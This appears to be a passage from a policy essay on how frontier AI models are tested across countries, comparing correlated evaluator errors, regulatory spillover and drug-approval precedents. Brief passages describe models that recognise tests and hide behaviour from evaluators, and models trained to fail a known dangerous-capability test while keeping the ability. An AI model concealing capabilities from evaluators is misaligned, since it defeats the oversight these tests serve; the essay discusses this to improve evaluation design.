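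The experiment used small programs and a single problem, and its subjects were building software, whereas evaluators look for dangers in a model that already exists. Knight and Leveson concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, not that they are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and reached a similar conclusion. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped a good deal, reducing the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

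Knight and Leveson's finding that people who never speak to each other can make the same mistakes also applies to evaluators. Their tenfold excess of shared failures doesn't apply to evaluators who fail much more often than the programs in their experiment did. Two institutes that each miss 30% of dangers would both miss 9% if their errors were independent and 30% if their errors were perfectly correlated, which is only 3.3 times as many.

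### Using a different method

The reason is that some dangers are harder to find than others. Suppose a quarter of dangers are hard and any institute misses 90% of them, while the rest are easy and any institute misses 10%. Each institute then misses 30% overall, as before. Two institutes that share nothing would still both miss the same 21% of dangers, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.57 between their misses. It would take five such institutes to catch more than the merged body, which catches 85%. Sah (1991) makes a related point about an engineering theorem that shows how to build a completely reliable system from unreliable parts. The theorem requires an infinite number of parts, and therefore an infinite cost.

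Adding an evaluator that uses a different method can catch more faults than adding another that uses the same one. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves that two applications of one method never do better than they would if their misses were independent, and do worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. Two different methods can do better than independence if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other.

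They illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters planted eight faults in each of two programs. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by reading the code, and 36 others by running tests. In the second program, readers missed one fault only 15% of the time while testers missed it 94% of the time. With another fault, readers missed it 81% of the time and testers 28%. From such figures Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults a pair of people would leave behind in that program:

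- Two readers would miss 25.3% of the faults.
- Two testers would miss 32.9%.
- One reader and one tester would miss 17.9%, fewer than the 21.7% that independence predicts.

This was so even though testers were on average slightly worse than readers. In the other program, one reader and one tester together would miss 19.9%, again less than two readers or two testers, although in that program the mixed pair would miss very slightly more than if their misses were independent.

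Putting these results into the formula gives correlations of 0.24 to 0.34 for two people using the same method. That range includes 0.29, the correlation at which the pair loses to the merged institute, so in the illustrative case neither merging two institutes that test in the same way nor keeping them separate would be clearly better. With different methods, the correlation was about zero in one program and −0.15 in the other, which makes the case for keeping both institutes much stronger. The experiment was small, though, with students and 16 planted faults.

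### Why AI evaluators might miss the same danger

Shared benchmarks are one of several features of frontier model testing that push r upwards. If North and South score Lantern on the same set of questions, both will miss any danger that the questions leave out. Even identical results would show little more than that both ran the test correctly.

The developer's control of access has a similar effect. The developer usually decides which version of a model evaluators receive, which tools they can use and how long they have access. If both institutes get a version that still refuses dangerous requests, or an earlier version than the one that goes on sale, they may miss the same ability even with completely different tests. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited both AISI's and CAISI's tests.

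Shared elicitation methods may matter most. If both institutes follow guidance that sets too small a token budget, both will report that Lantern can't complete the hospital attack. Harmonised guidance that set a large enough budget would remove this error everywhere at once. A common method lowers q if it is good, but it raises r either way.

Models that recognise tests are harder to deal with, because they could hide the same behaviour from every evaluator. Adding a third or fourth institute would do little to help. The best chance of catching such models is probably to vary the test environments so widely that no single clue identifies them all as tests.

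Evaluators also use AI models to grade the long records that tests produce, and researchers have measured how correlated AI graders' errors are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI graders to pick the better of two answers in cases where the right choice was known. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each correct 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the researchers' measure, the three together provided as much statistical information as about 1.4 independent graders.

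Buying graders from different companies may therefore add little. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as three Google models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find higher correlations between models from the same developer, so the evidence is mixed, but both studies found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. Pairs of one frontier grader and one weaker open-weight grader had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weak graders to six frontier ones doubled the number of effectively independent graders, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority vote of the three frontier graders from different companies was more accurate (93.3%) than that of the mixed group of eleven (91.5%).

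Comparing evaluators' reports won't reliably expose the misses they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts the contradictions that models have in common to detect shared errors, and finds that this check fails when a shared error is internally consistent. If two institutes both concluded that Lantern is harmless for the same bad reason, there would be no contradiction to notice.

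A better way to estimate r would be to copy the railway experiment. Somebody could train hidden abilities into some models, give several institutes a set of models without saying which have been altered, and count how often the institutes miss the same abilities. This would be much better than guessing, although planted dangers may be easier to find than real ones.

### The case for pooling

The strongest practical argument for a single evaluator is that there aren't enough good evaluators. A realistic cyber range takes months to build, and the specialists who build it could earn much more in industry. If North and South each build one, they may have nobody left to test whether Lantern could help someone make a pathogen. A merged institute could build one range and spend the rest of its effort on biology, which would catch dangers that neither institute was looking for.

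Access is also scarce. A developer has a limited number of engineers who can support outside testers in the weeks before a launch, and each extra group that holds a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests is another place somebody could steal it from. Two institutes with ten days each may never reach the difficult tests that one institute could run in twenty. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, treat the number of evaluators as a trade-off between the benefits of more evaluation and its costs, and the arithmetic of misses doesn't establish that the best number is always more than one.

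There is also some evidence that a strong single performer can beat a group. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The best combination of models was right 97% of the time, and the best single model 98%. The parallel is only partial, because two weak members can overrule a strong one in a majority vote. If either institute can block a release, a weak institute can't overrule a strong one's decision to block, though it can add false alarms.

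Separate evaluators may also produce results that nobody can compare. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that, without standard categories, two teams may mean quite different things when they call a model robust. Suppose North reports two break-ins in ten attempts and South reports none. If they used the same range and budget, the difference could be luck, and more attempts would show whether it was. If they used different ranges, budgets and versions of Lantern, a minister reading both reports can't tell whether they disagree, and the developer will naturally quote South's because it is more favorable.

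These are good arguments for pooling people and agreeing on definitions, but weaker ones for a single fixed test, because developers can train their models for it.

Developers usually train to the test to raise a score, but on a dangerous-capability evaluation they may prefer a low one. If Lantern's developer knows that every government will use the same 25-machine hospital network, it can train Lantern to refuse or fail tasks that resemble that test, and Lantern may keep the ability to attack other networks. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers who repeatedly fix the problems found in the official test and rerun it will gradually produce models that pass. If the test's questions and answers leak into training data, a model can also score highly from memory and look more dangerous than it is.

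A fixed world test would also miss the same dangers in every model, so a danger could go undetected in all frontier models in the same year. Knight and Leveson guarded against a version of this problem by generating a different set of 200 acceptance tests for each program, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

In the illustrative case, the merged institute's detection rate starts at 85%. If developers learn its test and the rate falls below 80.5%, the pair with a correlation of 0.5 does better, provided that developers haven't learned the pair's tests too. The merged institute could prevent this by writing new private tasks for each model. Separate institutes could also agree on a minimum token budget and a common way of reporting results, while keeping their tasks secret from developers and from each other. That would provide much of the benefit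 of pooling without giving every evaluator the same blind spots, but it wouldn't solve the staff shortage.

### Getting a finding to someone who can act

A second evaluator helps only by catching dangers that the first misses. These make up (1−r)·q(1−q) of all dangers, which in the illustrative case is 21% when r = 0 and 10.5% when r = 0.5. These figures assume that someone acts on every finding. At r = 0.5, the gain falls to about 5% if only half of the second evaluator's findings lead to action, and to zero if none do, although the findings still improve knowledge.

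Engineers who use two programs for safety decide in advance what will happen if the programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a pair of programs that controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310. If the outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a delay and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. In both cases a different output from one program was enough to trigger the safe option, and nobody had to work out first which program was right.

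Frontier model testing has no equivalent, since AISI can't stop a release and needn't pass its findings to a regulator that could. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that regulators use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a release, with the power to demand more tests or stronger safeguards first. For North's finding to affect a release in South, South's regulator would also need to receive the finding, understand how North obtained it, and have the legal power to use it, much as a drug regulator can learn from what happens in foreign markets.

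The timing of a finding also matters, because no regulator can get Lantern's weights back once the developer has published them. If the developer has kept Lantern on its own servers, a finding after release can still lead to a new safeguard or a withdrawal.

Institutes also need to know about each other's refusals. In Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, firms that share no information can't tell a new project from one the other has already rejected. If rejected projects were labelled, firms could apply a different standard to them. Without such a label, Lantern's developer could fail in North and present the same model in South as a first submission.

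## Theory: when do different rules drive developers away, and when do they raise standards everywhere?

A developer whose model fails North's safety evaluation may still be able to launch it in South. Whether it does depends largely on how much each market is worth and how much it costs to comply with the rules. Scholars disagree about whether such differences in rules will drive developers away from stricter markets or raise standards everywhere.

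The pessimistic prediction is a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract companies or avoid losing them. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* applies it to AI, warning that developers may move to countries with fewer restrictions if safety audits become too burdensome. The article gives no data on how often this happens. But *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) reports that businesses in other industries have not relocated in large numbers to escape strict pollution rules or high corporate taxes.

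The optimistic prediction is that strict rules in a large market raise standards elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in 1995, with the state's car emission rules as his main example. A carmaker that wants to sell in California has to meet the state's limits, and may find it cheaper to build every car to those limits than to make two kinds.

The effect may not extend far beyond cars. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the cost of pollution control in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". One likely reason is that factories do much of this spending, and a factory in Ohio can sell its products in California without meeting California's rules.

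### The Brussels effect

Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended Vogel's idea to the whole world. In the Brussels effect, companies adopt EU rules globally because they want to sell in Europe, without any treaty. They may then lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on domestic competitors. Bradford gives five conditions:

1. The market is too valuable to give up. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars affected Japanese and Korean manufacturers, but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe.
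2. The regulator has the expertise to enforce its rules and the power to shut out companies that break them.
3. The government wants strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can go abroad.
5. The company can't split its product or conduct between markets, or would lose money by doing so.

In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) says that the fifth condition matters most to the theory. The obstacle to splitting can be legal, technical or economic. Two global companies can't merge in some countries and stay separate in others, for example, so the strictest competition authority can decide the matter for everyone. The fifth condition is also the one least certain to hold for frontier models.

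### A worked example

Suppose Lantern's developer can earn 100 in South, which has lax rules, and 30 in North, which has strict ones. North's rules cost 10% of revenue wherever the developer applies them, plus a fixed 5 for testing. Keeping a separate version for each region costs 12. The table shows what the developer has left after these costs, both in this case and if North's market is worth only 10.

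| Developer's choice | North worth 30 | North worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One compliant version everywhere | 0.9 × 130 − 5 = 112 | 0.9 × 110 − 5 = 94 |
| Two versions | 100 + 27 − 5 − 12 = 110 | 100 + 9 − 5 − 12 = 92 |
| Leave North | 100 | 100 |

If North is worth 30 to the developer, it sells the compliant version everywhere, and South gets North's safeguards without passing a law. If North is worth only 10, it stops selling there.

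To generalise, let L be the value of the lax market, S the value of the strict one, c the share of revenue that compliance costs, T the cost of testing and D the cost of keeping two versions. Subtracting the totals for each pair of choices gives two conditions:

**One version is better than two if D > cL**

**One version is better than leaving if (1−c)S > cL + T**

The size of North's market helps determine whether the developer stays there, but it doesn't appear in the first condition. Whether North's rules spread to South depends on how much the developer would lose by applying them there. If South's market grows to 200, the developer earns 210 with two versions and 202 with one, so South gets the laxer version. Tougher rules can have the same result. If South's market stays the same size but compliance costs 15% of revenue instead of 10%, the developer earns 108.5 with two versions and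 105.5 with one.

In AI, the market values stand for subscriptions, business contracts and anything else a developer gains by operating in a region. The 10% covers safeguards that cost money to run or put customers off, such as monitoring, or refusals that also block harmless requests. The 5 covers evaluations, outside evaluators and reports. The 12 covers separate safeguards, checks on users' locations, and duplicate updates and support. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also considers whether a company's products already differ by region, in which case another difference would presumably cost less. Nobody has published reliable figures for any of these costs for a frontier model, and the example leaves out reputation, fines and the option of launching late in North.

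Even so, small countries have a reason to harmonise. Suppose North is three countries worth 10 each. If only one of them adopts the strict rules, the developer earns 120 by leaving it and at most 112 by staying, so it leaves. If all three adopt the same rules and accept one set of tests, the developer earns 112 by staying and 100 by leaving all three. If each requires its own tests at a cost of 5, staying earns 102, only 2 more than leaving all three.

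### Testing is hard to divide, and release is easy

A developer trains one expensive model and sells it in many places. If Lantern can complete the hospital attack, it can do so wherever the customer lives. Once the developer has tested Lantern for North, it also knows about the danger in South, even if South didn't require a test. Running a second, weaker evaluation for South would save it nothing. The main exception is when the regional versions differ so much that a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

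A company that runs a model on its own servers can, however, vary its release by region. It can block a country, launch there six months later, or turn on a filter only for customers in North. This makes D small for safeguards that run alongside the model. D is larger for safeguards that go into training, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, because a version without them would need another training run. North's rules are therefore more likely to spread if they require safeguards in training. Information about dangers should spread more easily than either kind of safeguard, although South's government benefits only if the developer shares it.

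Different rules can even widen the range of tests a developer runs. Bradford points out that when countries are strict about different things and a company can't separate their markets, the company may meet a higher standard than any one of them requires. A developer that sells in both markets has to assess harmful manipulation for the EU and internal use for California, so it looks for more dangers than either requires. This works only while the developer considers both markets worth the effort of complying.

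Separate paperwork for each regulator adds work without revealing anything new. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) imagines a compliance team preparing five packages because every regulator has its own template. He proposes a standard summary that states which version evaluators tested, what access they had, how they elicited its abilities, and which statistics and hazards they covered. In the worked example, this would reduce T, and evaluators could still use different methods. Christoph expects a standard summary to appeal most to countries that import AI, since countries with their own AI industries may prefer to build up domestic testing even at a higher cost.

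### Internal deployment and open weights

The Brussels effect works because the regulator can withhold permission to enter a market the developer wants to sell in. If the developer uses Lantern only for its own research, it doesn't need that permission from any regulator.

North could still make access to its market depend on how the developer behaves everywhere, including internally. Suppose internal use is worth 60 to the developer and North's rules would also reduce that value by 10%. With North's market worth 30, complying everywhere earns 0.9 × 190 − 5 = 166 and leaving North earns 160, so the developer complies. If internal use is worth 200, complying earns 292 and leaving earns 300, so the developer leaves. It is better off leaving whenever internal use is worth more than 120. North's influence over internal use therefore shrinks as models do more of a developer's own work, which is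 also when internal use probably becomes more dangerous.

The government of the place where a developer has its staff and data centres can regulate internal use directly, as California has begun to do. But these rules are more exposed to a race to the bottom than rules on sales, because companies can move and their customers mostly can't. Moving a frontier developer would be slow and expensive, though, and few countries have the chips, electricity and specialists it would need. An agreement among those few might cover most internal use of frontier models, even if it fell far short of a global standard.

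Open-weight release is harder to control. Once Lantern's weights are online, people in North can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines. A developer that gives a model away may have little revenue in North to lose. North can fine a company that has offices or paying customers there, and it can stop local firms from hosting the model, but neither measure removes the copies people have already downloaded. To have much effect, a rule has to apply where the developer works, before the weights are published. The exception is a developer that also earns a lot from selling a hosted version, since North can threaten that income.

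### One institution or many

Governments could also create common rules through a central institution rather than relying on market pressure. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to weigh the options. They considered AI governance as a whole and wrote before any government had an institute for testing frontier models, so their lessons apply to evaluations only by analogy.

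Central institutions tend to have more power. Cihon and colleagues describe how the World Trade Organization was so influential that negotiators kept trade measures out of environmental treaties for fear of breaking its rules. Scattered institutions can work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Having many bodies is also expensive. Each needs its own experts, and poorer countries and campaign groups can't afford to attend every meeting.

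Central agreements, however, are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Frontier models would change several times during talks of that length. Seeking broad membership can also weaken the rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

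Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central body could be brittle, because its failure would bring down the whole system. A decentralized system fails only if all its bodies fail at once, though this is more likely if they share blind spots.

Each side has answers to these objections. Governments can make a central body more adaptable by giving its rules expiry dates or letting members add new parts later. Scattered bodies can coordinate without a central authority. Separate trade agreements also merged into the WTO, although that also took decades. Lobbyists find it easier to capture one institution than twenty, but the most powerful companies and countries can afford to send people to all twenty.

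Moving talks from one forum to another can help or hurt. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property away from a UN body where poorer countries had more influence. But campaigners against landmines got their treaty by leaving a slow forum for a new one. Governments that want stricter AI tests might do the same if a larger group can't agree. Cihon and colleagues conclude that an institution's design matters a great deal, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

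### When everybody follows the same bad rule

Bank regulation is a more specific warning about uniform rules. The Basel Accords set international standards for capital, the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb a bank's losses. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, argues that these standards helped turn an American housing crisis into the global financial crisis of 2008.

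Under the rules, a bank that lent $1,000 to a business needed $80 of capital. A $1,000 mortgage required $40, and $1,000 of highly rated securities backed by mortgages required only $16. The $40 of capital behind one mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of these securities. Banks in many countries bought them, often with short-term borrowing. When American homeowners began to default, lenders couldn't tell which banks held the bad loans and stopped lending to banks, which then had to sell assets at collapsing prices.

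Romano's best evidence is a comparison of banks with investors outside the Basel rules. Insurers, pension funds, mutual funds and hedge funds held fewer of these securities on average than banks did, and their holdings were less concentrated. This suggests that the capital rules influenced banks' holdings, although banks differ from pension funds in many other ways.

A global capability threshold could steer developers in a similar way if they all designed their models to stay just below it. But Romano does not object to every common rule. A simple limit on total borrowing wouldn't have favoured mortgage securities over other assets. A common minimum token budget would also be neutral.

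Critics reply that banks might have behaved alike anyway. *Appreciating diversity* summarises three reasons for this from the economists Charles Goodhart and Wolf Wagner: governments are likely to rescue banks that fail together, individual banks don't account for the risk that imitating others creates for the system, and managers follow the herd. Romano accepts that herding happens without regulation, but says that the Basel rules determined which way the herd went. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) also criticise the newer Basel III rules for ignoring how similar banks have become. They want regulators to encourage differences between banks, which different national rules alone might not achieve.

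A detail in Romano's own account also weakens the case for national rules, because it shows that separate rule-making didn't prevent the same mistake. The United States had not fully adopted the second Basel Accord when the crisis began, but its own rules let banks use credit ratings to decide how much capital these securities needed.

The other main reply is that different rules invite arbitrage. American Banker's *This is the absolute worst time to weaken global bank rules* says that before the first Basel Accord, international banks set up companies in countries with lighter supervision. Coffee, in *Extraterritorial Financial Regulation*, argues that some countries profit from hosting risky business because others bear most of the damage when it fails. The American insurer AIG took large risks through an unregulated British subsidiary, and in 2008 the US government had to bail it out with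 $182.5 billion in loans. Coffee wants the largest financial powers to apply their rules to their companies' activities abroad and to negotiate in the smallest group that can solve the problem. North's attempt to regulate Lantern's internal use would be a policy of this kind.

Agreements can also break down. In July 2025, Money and Banking's *Basel Endgame* warned that if the United States didn't adopt the final Basel III standards, other countries would have less reason to comply, which could start a race to the bottom. British and European authorities had already cited American inaction when they delayed parts of the rules.

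As a compromise, Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* proposes letting countries depart from the common rules if other members approve. The members would review each departure, keep monitoring it, and end it if it increased risk for the whole system. Something similar could work for evaluations. South could use its own tests if other institutes had checked that the tests found dangers planted in trial models.

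Romano's argument about banking supports varied testing much more than separate release decisions. She hopes that if countries have different rules, a mistake will mostly hurt the banks of the country that made it, but a mistaken decision to release Lantern could hurt people anywhere.

### Shopping inside a uniform system

Firms can also exploit differences between authorities that apply the same rules. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a product under supervision before selling it. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that if national authorities interpret the Act differently, companies may choose the most convenient authority, which she calls "sandbox arbitrage". National governments have a reason to be accommodating, since they hope their sandboxes will attract AI businesses.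 She proposes that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, issue firm common guidance while the sandboxes stay national. Carmakers can similarly choose which European authority approves a vehicle.

Differences of this kind are hard to see from outside. Howard Davies, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, says in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) that bank supervisors are good at presenting departures from international standards as minor variations. A government could do the same with AI by adopting a common test and then approving weak elicitation.

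Ahern's warning concerns high-risk products such as hiring software. For frontier models, the AI Office supervises developers directly, so they can't look for a more lenient national authority within the EU, though they can still look for a more lenient outside evaluator. The AI Office could reduce this risk by assigning evaluators itself or setting minimum conditions for their independence, access and token budgets.

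## Medicines: shared requirements, separate decisions

Medicines regulators have spent 36 years working out how much of their checking to share. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common technical requirements for testing drugs, but each regulator still decides for itself which drugs to approve. Unlike frontier model testing, this system has produced hundreds of cases in which two competent authorities judged the same product, with some record of what happened to the people who used it.

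### How ICH works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Commission, Japan's health ministry and the drug industry's associations from all three regions founded ICH in 1990. They aimed to remove differences between the technical requirements of the three big markets, according to *ICH*, a page by BfArM, one of Germany's medicines regulators. Such differences could force a company to repeat a study for each regulator.

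Membership has since spread beyond the founders. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) lists 25 members and 43 observers. ICH's members include China's regulator, and China is the most important country missing from NAAIMES, the network of AI testing bodies. Before joining, regulators must implement at least three basic guidelines, which cover how long a drug keeps in storage, how companies manufacture active ingredients, and how they run clinical trials (SBE News, 2025).

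A new guideline goes through five steps, which RAPS, the professional society for people who work in drug regulation, describes in a handbook:

1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry agrees on a draft technical document.
2. ICH's Assembly confirms that there is enough scientific agreement, and the regulators adopt the text as a draft guideline.
3. Each region holds a consultation, and the working group revises the draft in response.
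4. The Assembly adopts the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law.

The third and fourth steps can take well over a year. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports that ICH issued a draft of its revised guideline on storage testing in April 2025 and published the final version on 26 November 2026, so regulators can only now begin the fifth step.

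Some ICH members take a long time to adopt its guidelines. In 2020, ICH agreed on Q12, a guideline meant to simplify approval of changes in how companies make a drug. *A Global Industry Survey on Post-Approval Change Management and Use of Reliance* (Deavin, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) asked company experts about nine newer member countries in 2023. Only Brazil used any of the guideline's three main tools, and it used just one.

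ICH also designed a common application file, the Common Technical Document, which has five modules. The first holds administrative papers and differs by region. The other four contain summaries, manufacturing quality data, laboratory and animal studies, and trials in people. A company can send much the same file to every regulator, and each knows where to find a given result.

Of the four things a standard can set, ICH mostly sets the method of measurement. Regulators still set the threshold and the legal consequence. Neither the file nor the guidelines specify how much risk a given benefit justifies.

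### How often regulators agree

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses most new drugs for the EU and advises the European Commission, which decides whether to approve them. Kashoki and colleagues compared the EMA's and the FDA's decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 and found that they agreed in 91–98% of cases. The 91% figure is for first decisions, according to the summary of that study in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025). The agencies usually disagreed because they interpreted the same efficacy data differently. The next most common reason was that they had seen different data, often because the company applied to the EMA later, when it had more results.

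Even with agreement this high, a second regulator's review may add something, because two regulators that approve most applications will often agree by chance and can still differ considerably on which drugs to refuse. Suppose each agency approves 90% of applications. If they decided independently, they would still agree on 82%. With 91% agreement, each would refuse 4.5% of all applications while the other approved them, which is nearly half of each agency's refusals. The correlation between their refusals would be 0.5. The 90% approval rate is an assumption, and a different rate would change these results. High agreement also doesn't show that either agency was right.

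Lau and Seifert's own study covers more drugs, but its results need more careful interpretation. From 2013 to 2023, the FDA approved 583 new drugs and the EMA approved 424. Both agencies approved 347 during that period, while 185 had approval only from the FDA and 42 only from the EMA. If every approval by only one agency counted as a disagreement, the agencies would have agreed on only about 60% of these drugs.

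That would be a mistake, because a one-sided approval can mean that the company never applied to the other agency. Others reflect timing or record-keeping. The FDA granted 43 of its 185 one-sided approvals in 2023, the last year of the study, and the EMA may not have finished reviewing those drugs. Some drugs reach European patients through national procedures that the EMA's reports leave out. Nine of the EMA's 42 one-sided approvals were for COVID-19, for which the FDA mostly used emergency authorisations that the study didn't count.

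Lau and Seifert describe nine of the 227 one-sided approvals in which the other agency had refused the drug, chosen to show a range of reasons. They don't say how many such cases there were in total. The FDA refused five of the nine drugs and the EMA refused four. The FDA was worried that roxadustat, a treatment for anaemia, could cause blood clots, and asked for more trials. The EMA also identified this risk but approved the drug with a plan for managing it. With bulevirtide, a hepatitis drug, the FDA objected only to manufacturing and delivery. The EMA later reversed its refusal of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab.

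These cases are too few to establish which agency is stricter, but they show that each has refused at least one drug the other approved. A company looking for the more lenient agency would have to guess separately for each drug.

Cancer drugs provide a harder test, because regulators often approve them early, with limited evidence. *FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 cancer drugs that received expedited FDA approval between 2019 and 2023, before any other agency had approved them. Of the 39 trials behind those approvals, 34 had no comparison group and 38 assessed fewer than 200 patients. The table shows what regulators in Europe, Australia and Japan had done by January 2025.

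| | Europe | Australia | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later approved, out of 36 | 28 | 20 | 15 |
| Of these, through an expedited route | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Median time from the FDA application to the local one | 45 days | 362 days | 350 days |
| Assessed a different group of patients from the same trial | 16 of 24 | 4 of 16 | 8 of 11 |
| Used a different cut-off date for the data | 21 of 24 | 8 of 16 | 7 of 11 |

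Here too, the 21 drugs without approval in Japan include some that companies had not submitted and some still under review, so the total isn't a count of refusals. Public records don't separate these groups. Japan also restricts its expedited route to narrower circumstances, which partly explains why it used the route only once.

The last two rows are more informative. The regulators usually relied on the same trials as the FDA and almost always on the same measure of success. But the EMA typically used later data, with a median of 193 extra days of results, so it could notice a fading benefit that the FDA could not have seen when it decided. Separate decisions still give only limited protection when they rest on the same evidence, because a trial that is badly designed or leaves out the patients most at risk weakens every decision based on it.

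### Aducanumab

The most instructive disagreement concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by the American company Biogen. It removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen ran two large trials and stopped both early because they seemed likely to fail. When it reanalysed the data, the results were inconsistent.

In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab through its Accelerated Approval programme. The programme allows a company to sell a treatment for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that regulators expect to predict a real benefit. The drug clearly reduced plaques. The FDA accepted this as a surrogate for slower mental decline and required Biogen to confirm the benefit in a further trial.

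The EMA refused the drug because it found too little evidence that removing plaques helped patients and was concerned about abnormalities in their brain scans, which can indicate swelling or bleeding. Lau and Seifert point out that the EMA has an expedited route much like the FDA's. The agencies reviewed the same trials and agreed that the plaques had shrunk, but disagreed about what that proved.

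Harmonising trial methods further would not have settled this, and the same problem could arise with Lantern, the imagined frontier model. Its performance on a simulated hospital network is a surrogate for what a criminal gang could do with it. North and South could run the same test, get the same results, and still disagree about whether Lantern's failure in the simulation means real hospitals are safe.

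Later events did not show which agency was right, because Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial. The EMA's refusal had either protected European patients from a drug of doubtful benefit or denied them one that worked, but it did not affect what American doctors could prescribe.

### What a second regulator can catch

Thalidomide is the classic case of a separate decision that prevented harm. An American company applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly asked for more. In early 1961, she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage, and she began to ask about its effects in pregnancy. She still hadn't approved it late that year, when doctors abroad connected it with severe birth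 defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. About 17 were born in the United States, where the company could distribute the drug only for trials.

Kelsey's refusal to be hurried gave evidence of the birth defects time to arrive from other countries. A world authority would not necessarily have done worse, since its decision would have depended on whether Kelsey or one of her European counterparts reviewed the application. But if one early approval had been valid everywhere, American children would have been exposed along with the rest.

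A single case can't show whether waiting usually helps. In *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski and Wang (2008) looked for a general pattern in 293 drugs that the FDA approved between 1992 and 2002. They counted reports of serious harm, such as death or hospitalization, in the year of each drug's American launch and the next two years. They adjusted for sales, the type of disease, patients' age and sex, and how novel the drug was.

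A drug that reached the United States 12 months after its first launch elsewhere had about 20 fewer reports of serious harm a year than a drug launched first in the United States, a large difference given the average of 60. The length of the delay mattered, but being launched abroad first made no significant difference by itself.

The likely reason is that clinical trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. A side effect that affects one person in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a trial with 3,000 patients. If 100,000 people then take the drug abroad, about ten of them will have it, and doctors may begin to notice. Regulators elsewhere can then add a warning or ask for another study before their own patients are exposed.

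Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, studied FDA approvals from 1990 to 2004 and also found that drugs with longer foreign use caused fewer problems after American approval. But after accounting for the length of the wait, she found that drugs launched first in the United States caused fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad. This difference held for both novel and less novel drugs, so it doesn't merely reflect companies launching familiar kinds of drug in the United States first. Olson suggests that companies may choose the United States first when they have a particularly good application.

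The two effects are compatible, since a longer wait goes with fewer problems among drugs launched first abroad, while drugs launched first in the United States seem to be better to begin with. Grabowski and Wang's test, based on whether a drug was launched abroad first, could not separate these effects because, as Olson notes, it left out the length of the wait.

Both studies have weaknesses. Doctors report side effects voluntarily and may be quicker to report them for a new kind of drug. A report doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. Both studies also include only drugs that the FDA approved, so they leave out any dangerous drug it rejected and may understate the harm that separate decisions prevent. Olson cites Abraham and Davis, who found that the FDA had delayed or kept out risky drugs that were sold in Britain.

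Regulators can learn from foreign experience with a medicine only if another country approves it first, and patients in that country carry more of the risk.

### The cost of waiting

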